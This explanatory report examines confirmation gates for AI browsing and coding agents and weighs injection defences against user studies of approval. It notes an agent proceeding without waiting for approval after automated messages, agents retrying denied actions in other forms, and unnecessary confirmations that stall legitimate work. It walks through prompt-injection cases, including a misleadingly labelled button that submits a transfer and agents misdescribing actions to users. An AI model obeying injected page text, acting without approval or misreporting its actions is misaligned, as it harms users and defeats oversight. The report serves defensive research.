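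Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI rewrote the policy and retested selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the agent never to ask permission. It reports that the changes worked in the scenarios it retested. It says the attacks it still knows of typically need considerable preparation and either very permissive user requests or advanced techniques that combine several channels. Shapira and colleagues had found a year earlier that permissive requests played a similar role in attacks on Operator.

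A model may also ask for confirmation and then act without waiting for the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings appear in the same card, put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. Astra often asked the user for permission to take certain actions (81 per cent), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some cases its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. The challenges did not involve browsing, and Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the percentages don't carry over to shopping or email. The same failure could still occur there, because in a purely model-triggered gate the model also decides whether to wait, and it can continue without an answer unless software blocks the action.

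### How software can trigger the gate

Mozilla responded to Brave's report by adding a check outside the model, between the agent's decisions and the browser, which it calls an action firewall. Mozilla assumed that injected text will sometimes fool the model, so it designed the firewall to stop a fooled model from sending data away. The firewall works on forms, the parts of a page where a user enters and submits data.

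1. The model proposes to fill in a field or submit a form. Nothing has reached the browser yet.
2. The firewall looks up the field in the DOM, the browser's structured record of everything on the page. It checks what kind of field it is, where the value came from and whether a person has approved it.
3. If the field is a control that the agent needs for its work, such as a search box, a date picker or a slider, the agent may fill it in. The firewall stops the agent from filling in free-text or sensitive fields by itself.
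4. When the agent tries to submit, the firewall blocks any form containing data that the agent entered and nobody approved.
5. A form with only search boxes and similar controls may go through, but only to the same host, meaning the same web address, as the current page. If the firewall cannot identify the page's host, it blocks the submission.

The fifth rule exists because an attacker who writes the page can label anything a search box. Mozilla accepts that the label may deceive the software in step 3. The destination is harder to disguise, because the browser needs a real address to send the form to, and the firewall compares that address with the page's own. The rule stops a planted comment on a reputable site from sending data to the attacker's server. It would do less on a site the attacker owns, since data could reach the attacker without leaving the host. Other checks, such as the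 one on where a value came from, would have to provide the protection there.

The firewall also controls what the model learns about a block. When no user is present to approve an action, the firewall prints a note explaining how to proceed and shows it only to the person running the agent. The model is the component most exposed to the attacker, and if it could read the note, injected text could tell it to persuade the user to turn the firewall off.

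At the same time, Mozilla also started marking all text from web pages as external content before the model sees it. The software applies the marks reliably, but the model still has to act on them. The firewall is the stronger measure because it blocks an unapproved submission even if the model ignores the marks.

Forms are only one way for data or commands to leave a browser. Many web applications let the user send a message with a keyboard shortcut, which a gate that checks only for clicks on a "Send" button would miss. The gate has to treat the shortcut as a possible submission whenever the cursor is in a message or a form. Other sites send data with a script instead of a conventional form, so the gate would need to examine the outgoing request. Mozilla describes rules for forms but does not mention shortcuts, and its form rules would not catch data that leaks through the address of a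 page the agent opens.

Mozilla deployed the changes on 1 June 2026, and Brave's researchers confirmed that the vulnerability was fixed. Mozilla has not published attack success rates for the new design or how often it blocks legitimate work, so the argument for it depends mostly on how it is built. The missing data matters less than it would for a trained model, because anyone can work out from the rules what they will do with a given form. However, the rules still have to recognise forms correctly on millions of differently built sites.

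### The objection that fixed rules do not understand context

A rule based on form fields and destinations doesn't account for what the user wants. Suppose a user gives the agent their email address and asks it to sign them up for a newsletter. When the agent types the address into the form, a strict rule makes it stop and ask for confirmation, even though the user supplied the address for this purpose. On the next site, the agent changes a setting that makes the user's calendar public. This takes one click and enters no personal data into a form, so the software allows it without asking. A competent model would probably get both cases right.

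Shapira and colleagues describe the same difficulty with restrictions on agents in general, since strict ones prevent legitimate work and loose ones miss important attacks. They observed that even Operator, with its model-triggered gate, could interrupt users over steps they expected it to perform automatically. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card also lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the unwanted behaviours the company tests for.

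Developers can partly answer the objection by using the rules as a minimum. The software asks whenever a rule matches, and the model can ask in other cases but cannot cancel a question required by a rule. In the calendar example, the model could detect that the switch exposes private appointments and ask before using it. If an injection led the model to treat publishing the calendar as part of the task, the user would miss that extra question but still get every question the rules require.

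Suppose fixed rules require confirmation for 70 of 100 harmful actions that an injection might produce, and a misled model still asks the user about half of any set of harmful actions. The model alone would ask about 50 of the 100. Adding the rules would raise the number of confirmation requests to 85, because the rules would cover 70 and the model would ask about half of the remaining 30. If a better injection stopped the model from asking at all, the rules would still require confirmation for 70. An attacker who knew the rules would concentrate on the other 30, so the rules are most useful when they cover the most damaging actions.

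Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has also had a company-wide policy for high-risk actions and let developers add their own, but the model applies both. An injection that changes how the model interprets an action can make it skip the questions required by the company's policy as easily as those a developer added. For a minimum set of questions to hold under attack, software rather than the model has to enforce it.

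Shapira and colleagues suggest that the additional questions could come from a second model that sees only the user's original task and the proposed action. Because this model never reads the page, injected text cannot reach it directly. It can easily detect that posting a comment is not part of summarising an article. A redirect would be harder to judge, since the second model cannot check whether the article has really moved to another site. Giving it the agent's reasoning would help, but that reasoning may repeat the attacker's account of the situation, which could mislead the second model too.

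Using rules as a minimum does not reduce unnecessary questions, because the combined gate asks at least as often as the rules alone. The model cannot waive the newsletter question, however clear the context is. If it could, an attacker would again have a way to remove questions. Any exemption has to come from the user or the developer, by a route that the page cannot influence.

If the developer's software supplies the agent's starting address, Tabstack's firewall treats that as consent to interact with that site. An address the agent chose does not count, because a page may have influenced the choice. Developers can also list trusted hosts, but the firewall exempts a form only if the current page and every destination of the form are on the list. If developers switch the whole firewall off, the model that has been reading the page decides what to submit. Mozilla attaches prominent warnings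 to this option.

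## Whether the request shown to the user matches the action

At a confirmation gate, the user has to judge the action from what the request shows. The argument for gates therefore assumes that the request describes the action accurately (its third premise) and that the action that runs afterwards is the one the user approved (its fifth). The third premise failed when Operator described the emailed survey as one the user had requested.

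### How a request can look harmless when the action is not

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, describe the problem with a short piece of notation. Let a be the action the agent is about to take, and θ(a) its true parameters: what kind of action it is, which site receives it, who the recipient is and how much money is involved. Let σ be the description the user sees. In an ordinary confirmation,

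σ = f(ℓ, m)

where ℓ is a label on the page, such as the text of a button, and m is text the model has written. An attacker who wrote the page controls ℓ directly and has some influence over m, because the model has read the page. The true parameters do not appear on the right-hand side, so the action can change while the description stays the same. The user compares σ with what they asked for, and the attacker succeeds if θ(a) is harmful but σ looks like the user's request.

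Researchers have shown that attackers can make an approval dialog misdescribe the action the user is approving. Weng (2026) writes in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that the vendors who received a report of the problem classed it as outside their threat models, meaning the attacks they undertake to defend against.

A faithful confirmation replaces f with a different function:

σ = g(θ(a), I)

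Software outside the model reads the parameters from the action itself, compares them with the instruction the user typed, and shows the user the result somewhere the page cannot alter. This comparison is needed because the same payment may be theft if the user did not ask for it.

### The "Save draft" button

In Irshad and colleagues' clearest example, a user asks the agent to save a transfer as a draft. The page's only visible button is labelled "Save draft", but pressing it submits a transfer of 5,000 to a recipient the user never named. The table shows what the user would see in each kind of confirmation request.

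| | Ordinary confirmation | Verifiable Action Card |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the description | The button's label | The form that the button submits |
| Action | Save draft | Transfer |
| Recipient | Not shown | The attacker's address |
| Amount | Not shown | 5,000 |
| Origin of these values | Not shown | The page |
| Warning | None | Elevated risk |

The user can infer from the ordinary confirmation only that the agent is about to do what they asked, so even a careful user would approve. The card shows that the agent is about to send money from the account to a stranger, which saving a draft would not involve. The user can refuse without knowing whether the page is malicious or just badly built.

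### Trusted displays before browsing agents

Designers of digital signatures faced a similar problem. A signature is supposed to guarantee that nobody has altered a file, but *Hiding Malicious Content in PDF Documents* (2012) explains that a PDF can contain instructions that change what appears on the screen without invalidating the signature. Someone could therefore sign a contract that looked different when the other party opened it. The principle of "what you see is what you sign" was the response, and it requires the display to match the content that the signature covers. Hardware wallets, small devices that approve payments, apply this principle by sending the transaction details from a secure chip straight to their own screen, so malware on the user's computer cannot change them.

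Weng adapts this principle to coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer, and calls the result "consent integrity". It has four conditions. Trusted software must write the description from the action itself, and the description must include every fact that matters for security. It must reach the user through a channel that the agent cannot write to, cover up or answer. The user's approval must apply only to that action.

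These conditions are harder to meet for an agent than for a wallet. A payment is a fixed piece of data that a chip can decode, whereas an agent's command may be disguised or may start a program that no software can fully inspect. The agent also normally writes the description, and it is the component under attack. Weng built the parts that analyse a command and tie the approval to it, but assumed the protected channel already existed. Irshad and colleagues built a browser version that includes the channel.

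### How the Verifiable Action Card works

The first of the card's five components marks everything from the page, including button labels, as untrusted data before the model reads it. Irshad and colleagues don't expect this to stop injections on its own, and describe the marks as a signal for a later risk check. However, the rule they publish for that check compares the values in the form directly with the user's typed instruction, without using the marks. The marking therefore mostly affects whether the model attempts a harmful action.

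When the agent is about to press "Save draft", the software finds the button in the DOM and then the form it belongs to. It reads the address the form will be sent to and the values in its fields, including fields that do not appear on the screen. It uses this information to show the recipient and the 5,000 on the card.

The software recognises a recipient by the field's name or by a value that looks like an email address, and an amount by field names such as "price" or "total". The page's author chooses those names, so the card is less independent of the page than the notation suggests, and an unusually built form could cause the card to omit the recipient. The published procedure also keeps only one recipient and does not collect the text of a message. This is probably enough for a payment, but a user approving an email would want to see all its recipients and its text.

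The browser then displays the card in its own interface, outside the web page. The page has no access to that part of the screen, so it can't hide the recipient, add reassuring text or move the important lines out of view. "Deny" is the most prominent button and is selected by default.

The software raises the risk level if the recipient is an outside party the user never named, if the amount does not appear in the user's instruction, or if the user asked only for information and the agent is trying to submit something. Like Mozilla's firewall, it detects submissions from the structure of the page rather than from labels. If all the values come from the user, it shows a lighter request that needs one tap.

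Finally, as the request leaves the browser, the software compares its recipient and amount with the stored values the user approved. If either differs, it cancels the action and shows a new card.

### What the tests showed

Irshad and colleagues wrote 24 scenarios, each on its own web page. Thirteen were attacks, and 11 were legitimate tasks such as sending a contact form or making an authorised $20 payment. They compared four conditions: no gate, an ordinary confirmation based on the page's label, the card, and the card without the marking of page text. A local server recorded what each page received, so an agent could not pass a test by claiming to have finished. They report 293 trials on five models and a smaller, separate run on GPT-4.1.

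| Condition | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed | Confirmations per legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 78% | 80% | 0.00 |
| Ordinary confirmation | 72% | 77% | 1.00 |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% | 0.94 |
| Card without marking | 0% | 77% | 0.95 |

The ordinary confirmation interrupted the user once per task and stopped very few attacks. It stopped none of the "Save draft" transfers. The card interrupted the user about as often, and no attack succeeded. It reduced task completion only slightly, since agents failed about a fifth of the legitimate tasks even with no gate. Removing the marks did not change the attack success rate, as expected, since the risk rule doesn't use them.

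The 0 per cent result comes from a test in which a simple rule simulated the user and no person took part. With the ordinary confirmation, the simulated user approved unless the text contained one of five alarming words, such as "delete" or "pay", that was missing from the instruction. With the card, the simulated user refused whenever the risk level was elevated. The result therefore shows that the software flagged the attacks or caught them at the final check, but not that people would read the card and refuse.

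The simulated user follows a different rule in each condition, searching for words in one and obeying a warning in the other, although Irshad and colleagues write that the human is identical and only what the human sees differs. A dialog that showed only "Save draft" next to the same warning would also have scored 0 per cent with this simulated user. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a truthful description from the effect of the warning in the drop from 72 to 0 per cent.

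The card blocked none of the legitimate tasks, but the design of the tasks made this likely. Each task either involved no outside recipient or had the user state the recipient and amount in the instruction. In practice, a user who asks an agent to pay a builder's invoice expects it to find those details on the page. The card would flag the account and amount as values the user never named, whether the account belonged to the builder or to an attacker. A user who sees this warning with every invoice has little reason to take it as a sign of an attack.

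Names cause similar trouble. One attack in the suite used an address resembling that of a person named in the task. To catch it, the software had to require the address or its domain to appear in the instruction. A user who writes "email Sarah" would then get a warning even if the agent used Sarah's real address. *PerMIT* (2026) requires each sensitive value to match, byte for byte, something the user typed or has already accepted for that tool. This rule is stricter but could be less tiresome over time, because the user could accept the builder's account number once and would only have to decide again if the number were different.

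Checks should consider the user's request as well as the source of each value, even though trusting any value from a reputable source would produce fewer warnings. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested 50 attacks in which the agent used a trusted value that the user had not requested. An example would be sending a file to the wrong person in the user's address book. A check on only the value's source allowed all 50 attacks, while a check that also considered the user's request blocked them all.

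The number of trials in the card study also varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, both from 2025, account for 248 of the 293 trials. The other three models had 20, 18 and 7 trials, from an earlier pilot on part of the suite. The paper gives the number of scenarios as 24 in most places but as ten in its discussion of validity. These problems make the percentages for individual models unreliable. They matter less for the main idea, because the software reads the form after the model decides and reads the same values whichever model pressed the button.

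### Tests with approvers that had to judge for themselves

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, came closer to testing whether a truthful description helps. They used 15 current language models as approvers, a role some products already give to models, and had each judge 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests that resembled attacks. The models saw either the agent's own description or a card that trusted software had built from the real action, and had to decide for themselves whether the action matched the user's task.

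The models caught 30 per cent of the attacks when shown the agent's description and 98 per cent when shown the card. In one case, the user wanted a report emailed to their boss, but the actual email also had an outsider in the BCC field. All 15 models approved the email when shown the description, which didn't mention the BCC, and refused it when shown the card. These results support the case for faithful confirmation better than the 0 per cent figure does, but they are evidence about language models, not people.

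When shown the card, the models also refused 16 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with none when shown the descriptions. Placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages caused most of these refusals, and the rate would have been about 2 per cent without those cases. Still, a card that shows more gives the approver more to object to, so a product would need to display messages and files in a form users recognise.

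Kodathala and colleagues also varied what the card contained, using simulated people with assumed error rates. A card with only the payee and amount let through 20 per cent of attacks, compared with 6 per cent for a full card, because it did not show an email's text or extra recipients. The Verifiable Action Card has a similar gap for messages. When the card showed the agent's explanation beside the true values, attacks on an approver who trusted the explanation succeeded 54 per cent of the time, no better than with no trusted card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5 per cent. The language models mostly ignored the explanation, but a person in a hurry may prefer a friendly sentence to a list of fields.

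### Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

A truthful request is of little use if the action can change after the user approves it. Kodathala and colleagues explain that European rules for online payments address this problem by requiring the code a payer enters to be linked to the amount and payee on the screen, so that changing either makes the code invalid. Approval binding likewise links the user's approval to a specific agent action, so that changing the action makes the approval invalid.

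Web pages often change for innocent reasons, such as an advertisement loading and pushing a button down the page, or a ticket price refreshing. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites that changed between the agent's look at the page and its next action. All ten agents failed in some cases. Those that clicked on screen coordinates hit whatever had moved into that position. Those that selected elements from the page's structure mostly handled layout changes, but they still acted on outdated values, such as a price that had since risen above the user's limit.

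In these tests the gap was the few seconds the model took to plan. A confirmation gate lengthens it because the agent also has to wait for the user. If a task in a cloud browser pauses overnight for approval, the page may change in the hours before the agent acts.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy records every relevant change to the page's structure, text and layout while the model is planning, then checks the record just before the agent acts. If anything has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent had failed in all 14 cases without the check and failed in none with it. A written warning in the model's instructions made no measurable difference. A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the action, because browsers offer no way to do both in one step.

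This method reacts to any relevant change, so a page with rotating advertisements could cause constant alerts. The Verifiable Action Card's final step checks only whether the values leaving the browser are the ones the user approved, regardless of when or how often the rest of the page changed. But it protects only the values it compares, so a page could alter the text of a message after approval without triggering it.

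There is less evidence for the card's final check than for the description. One attack in the suite changed the payee after approval. It succeeded against the ordinary confirmation, but the final check blocked it. Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests on changing pages to future work.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems that developers use to run agents. In four of the eight where they could measure binding, the action could still change after it was approved. In their scripted tests, substitution always succeeded when an approval covered a whole session and never when it covered the exact action, because the software would then run only the stored version. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) also limits each approval to one execution, so that an agent can't use one approval to make the same payment twice.

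Even an unchanged action can have a different effect from the one the user expected. For example, if a user approves an email to a mailing list and someone adds an outsider to the list before the agent sends it, the email goes to the same address but also reaches the outsider. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* measured this problem in 1,377 actions that models proposed in simulated services. When the approval covered only the command or its arguments, 7.8 per cent of the actions had a broader effect than the user had agreed to. None of these broader effects occurred when the system rehearsed the action first, showed the user the resolved effect (in the mailing-list example, the actual recipients), and checked again just before running it.

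A browser usually can't test an action on someone else's website before taking it. It can show what it will send, but the site determines what happens next. This limits θ(a) itself, since the form contains the information the browser has about the action, not everything the site will do. When Atlas asked Amazon's assistant to place an order, an accurate confirmation card would have shown a chat message going to Amazon, because the purchase happened at Amazon's end.

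A card for a single action also leaves out the steps that came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that a request repeat the user's original restriction word for word and state the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones. In the Amazon case, it would have helped the user to know that the agent had already changed the delivery address before writing to the assistant. But working out the combined effect is harder than copying values from a form.

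### Agents that work from screenshots

The Verifiable Action Card was designed for agents that receive a list of the page's buttons and fields, but OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, the model behind Operator, works from screenshots. Such an agent specifies a click only as a pair of pixel coordinates, as the list of actions in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) illustrates. The coordinates do not include a recipient or an amount, or even whether there is a button at that position.

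Software could generate a description of the click from the screenshot, but this would not help in the "Save draft" example. The fields containing the recipient and the 5,000 are not visible, so the screenshot shows only the misleading label. Even if a second model read the screenshot perfectly, the user would still see a request to save a draft.

On an ordinary web page, the gate can use the browser to look up which element is at the click's coordinates, find the button and read its form before passing on the click. This does not work for a remote desktop that reaches the agent only as a picture, and it works poorly on pages that draw their own controls as images. Irshad and colleagues leave agents that rely on vision to future work.

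Some designers are trying to give such agents more structure. *Tactile* (2026) has the agent choose among interface objects where the system can identify them, so developers can inspect what it selected and what happened next. It falls back on visual control when nothing more reliable is available, and then a gate would again have only pixels to work with. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) adds a partial form of binding. If the agent's screenshot is out of date, the software sends no input and returns a new screenshot for the agent to plan from. This can prevent a click on a button that has moved, but it cannot detect a change in a field that was never on the screen.

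Software that can't read an action should tell the user so. Weng's prototype marks commands it cannot analyse as "uninspectable". On a public collection of 1,330 ways to misuse ordinary system commands, it flagged 90 per cent and let 10 per cent through as harmless, all of them involving tools on its trusted list. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it marked 87 per cent as uninspectable, mostly because the tool was not on the list. A longer list would mean fewer interruptions but more missed attacks. The figures for screenshots would be different, but a gate that received only click coordinates would also have to either pass clicks it could not read or ask about nearly all of them.

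An agent that controls the whole screen might be able to press the "Approve" button itself. Placing the confirmation card in the browser's own interface protects it only if the agent can click only inside the web page. Sending the request to the user's phone would avoid this problem. Kodathala and colleagues found that a phone gave no measurable advantage over a trusted display on the same computer, but the agent never controlled that display in their experiments.

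## Whether people notice and refuse a harmful request

The argument's fourth premise is that the user will notice when an action is harmful and refuse it. This can fail even when the confirmation request is accurate and tied to the action that will run. If an attacker has replaced the account number on a builder's invoice, for example, the user may approve the request without reading it. They may also read it but be unable to tell whose account it is, or assume the account is right because they were expecting to pay the builder that amount.

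Showing fewer confirmation requests, or making them more noticeable, could help users who don't read them. A fuller description could help users who can't judge whether the action is harmful. These changes don't help much if the user has read an accurate description and it seems to match what they asked for.

### Requests that users approve without reading

Before installing an application, Android users in 2012 saw a list of the permissions it wanted and could cancel if the list seemed excessive. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and ran a laboratory study. According to slides by Egelman (2012), a co-author, 17.5 per cent of survey respondents claimed to look at permissions. In the laboratory, 17 per cent looked at them during installation, and 42 per cent did not know permissions existed.

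People who use AI agents report similar habits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) screened 16 agent users before an experiment and found that only three read approval requests carefully. Thirteen used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. The sample is small, but the button makes inattention riskier because one careless click also stops later requests from appearing.

The largest figures come from a coding agent, which asks for approval far more often than a shopping agent would. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

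Anthropic also commissioned a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

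The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention to requests after approving many harmless ones. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random, so the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked through fastest.

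The testers' own files were not at risk, which may have made them less careful. Earlier laboratory research on browser warnings found such an effect. In one study, 53 per cent of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36 per cent of those using their own passwords. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a poor result for human review, since it was announcing an automated replacement. The 13.6 per cent figure may therefore be too low for people protecting their own accounts, though the true figure would have to be much higher to support the fourth premise.

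### Browser warnings that people heeded

People heed some security messages. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied 25.4 million warnings from May and June 2013, using data Chrome and Firefox collected from consenting users. People clicked through to the page on between 9 and 23 per cent of malware and phishing warnings, so most of these warnings worked.

The results were worse for warnings that the browser could not verify a site's identity. Users clicked through 33.0 per cent of these in Firefox and 70.2 per cent in Chrome. Both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem, so their designs probably account for some of the difference. Firefox required three clicks to continue and remembered the exception by default, whereas Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on every visit. The study can't separate the effect of the extra clicks from that of seeing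 fewer warnings, but it found that attention fell as warnings became more frequent.

Warnings that interrupt people also seem to protect them better than passive ones. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier experiment in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails. The attack succeeded against 90 per cent of those who saw Internet Explorer's passive warning, 45 per cent of those who saw its interrupting warning, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

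A phishing warning is good evidence of danger, because the browser shows it only when a site is on a list of suspected attackers, and nearly all of these warnings are correct. A confirmation gate also interrupts the user, but a gate on payments appears before every payment, so its appearance is no evidence that a particular payment is harmful. In this respect the gate is closer to Android's permission list, which few people read.

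### Requests that users read but cannot judge

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much better people judge requests when they see more information. Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 actions proposed by an agent working with email, documents or purchasing. Half the actions broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, an injected instruction made the agent copy raw invoice data into a report meant to contain only totals.

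The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four kinds of request.

| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

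When people were given more information, the share of harmful actions they approved fell by more than half, but they took longer and got less legitimate work done. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Reorganising them may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the estimated effect ranged from a 19.7-point drop in harmful approvals to a 3.8-point rise.

These volunteers made only 12 decisions and had no task other than reviewing, so fatigue is unlikely to explain most of their mistakes. Even with the best display, they approved about a quarter of the harmful actions. Language models acting as approvers caught 98 per cent of attacks when Kodathala and colleagues showed them the true action. The attacks were different, but the gap is a reason not to assume that people will do as well as models when a confirmation shows the true action.

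Requests from coding agents are often even harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found uninformative approval requests in 31 of them. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but it shows only the script's name, and the script can contain any code.

Better displays can also make people overconfident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people check records of an agent's actions. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, one design helped people find errors faster but increased their false confidence.

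### Harmful requests that fit the task

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them, though no attacker was involved.

The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of those that went beyond the task. Most (88 per cent) let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 per cent let it post publicly that the user was travelling. About 35 per cent let it read private messages, and the same share let it add travel insurance.

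That figure is not quite an error rate, because a user might welcome a call to the airport once the agent suggests it, and no real money or data was at stake. But it suggests people judge a request partly by whether it seems helpful, which an attacker can exploit. Shapira and colleagues steered Operator with text that appeared to support the user's task, and an action presented that way may look reasonable to the user too.

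People are also poor at noticing that an agent has been compromised. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 participants realistic tasks with a compromised agent, such as choosing between job candidates when a hidden note in a CV had influenced the agent's advice. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the attack and 2.7 per cent identified it correctly, although 75.3 per cent had been confident they could notice AI risks. In some scenarios technical experts did worse, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output.

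The 8.6 per cent figure measures noticing, not refusal. A gate would point the user to a particular action, so people might well do better with one. The closest study of browsing is *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which people could watch an agent on manipulative web pages and approve or veto its actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* summarises the result as mixed, because supervision helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and took mental effort. The study tested manipulation of the agent through page design, not through injected instructions.

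No study appears to have measured how often people refuse injected requests from a browsing agent. The available evidence comes from office tasks, coding and agents that overreach on their own. It gives no reliable refusal rate for browsing agents, but it makes the fourth premise doubtful.

### How rare attacks weaken attention

In most of these studies, harmful requests were much more common than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose that in ordinary use a user receives 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The user is unusually good at judging them, and refuses 90 per cent of the harmful requests and only 1 per cent of the legitimate ones.

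| | Hostile | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| Approved | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| All requests | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The user refuses nine of the ten attacks, which is a recall of 90 per cent. Their precision is only about 8 per cent, because 100 of their 109 refusals stop something they wanted, so refusing will nearly always seem to them to have been a mistake.

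Users see the inconvenience of refusing a request far more often than the benefit, which makes them less likely to refuse a harmful one. Refusing a legitimate payment stops the task and leaves them to sort it out, but nothing happens when they refuse an attack, so they may never learn that it was one. An attack they approve may also go unnoticed for weeks.

A user who approved everything would make 10 mistakes, compared with about 101 for the careful user. Ignoring reading time, the careful user is still better off if an attack does more than about 11 times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. But at 16.3 seconds per decision, the median for the short descriptions in the volunteer study, reading 10,000 requests takes about 45 hours. With the display that produced the fewest harmful approvals, it takes about 92 hours.

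Few people would spend that long looking for ten attacks, especially if they didn't know there were any. The volunteer study avoided this problem by making half of its actions harmful, but habituation would become the main risk if violations were rare, according to its paper.

### Stronger warnings, default refusals, plans and undo

Designers could keep ordinary confirmations plain and use stronger wording for risky ones. The browser studies support this, and Li and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt the user and are easy to verify. They also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently by making it seem open about its risks, so a warning that merely sounds careful could do harm.

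Stronger wording also requires a reliable way to pick out risky requests, but the Verifiable Action Card's rule would flag ordinary invoices too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, which found that people habitually accept consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate. The simulated user in the card's tests obeyed every warning, but a real user might ignore one after seeing 50 false alarms.

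Making refusal the default protects users who don't answer or who press Enter without reading, but not those who click "Approve" out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to proceed after a user denies permission, so an injected agent might ask for the same thing in a different form. If the user had an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing each time, at least one of three attempts would get through 27 per cent of the time.

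Users can also refuse whole kinds of action in advance, but few seem willing to. One group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. For private information, "never" would have blocked two unnecessary actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't know this when they set the rule, so choosing "ask" was reasonable.

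Participants who had set rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. Yan cannot explain why they approved so many. They still reported feeling highly in control, so users' satisfaction with a permission system is weak evidence that it protects them.

Users may pay more attention when they review a plan before the agent starts than when they approve individual actions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers monitored a coding agent little while it worked, and put more effort into setting controls and planning with it beforehand. However, users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the approach.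 A plan like the one Chrome now asks users to approve also comes too early to reveal most injections, so it restricts an attacker only if software later checks the agent's actions against it.

For easily reversed actions, Yan suggests replacing approval with a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or with an option to undo afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action is recoverable. A countdown or undo option would suit a changed calendar entry or a message moved to the bin, and would leave the user with fewer requests to read. Neither can retrieve data that has already gone to an attacker. The user also has to notice the problem in time, and in one attack Li and colleagues describe, a mail agent steals data and then deletes the evidence.

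### Asking less often without missing the attacks

Akhawe and Felt recommended limiting the number of alerts people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*. In the example above, suppose software could handle 9,000 of the legitimate requests without asking the user and still show the user all ten hostile ones. At the same refusal rates, the user would refuse about 19 requests, nine of them hostile, so nearly half of the refusals would be justified instead of one in twelve.

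Yan's experiment partly tests this idea. In a third group, an automated reviewer handled eight harmless actions itself and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. Unwanted actions therefore made up 70 per cent of the requests, compared with 39 per cent for people asked about every action. But participants in the third group approved 46 per cent of the unwanted actions, no better than the 40 per cent among people asked about every action. A session of 18 actions is too short to show much fatigue, so fewer requests might still help over months of use. But the result suggests that removing harmless requests won't by itself improve people's judgment of the rest.

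One way to remove confirmation requests is to let users approve a narrow range of actions. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people could, for example, allow emails only to addresses at one company. They granted limited permissions like this 3.5 times as often when the interface offered suitable options.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the origin of data to decide when an agent must ask the user for confirmation. They define autonomy as the fraction of consequential actions an agent can take without human approval while preserving security. Their system, Prudentia, labels data and tracks where it goes, a technique called information-flow control.

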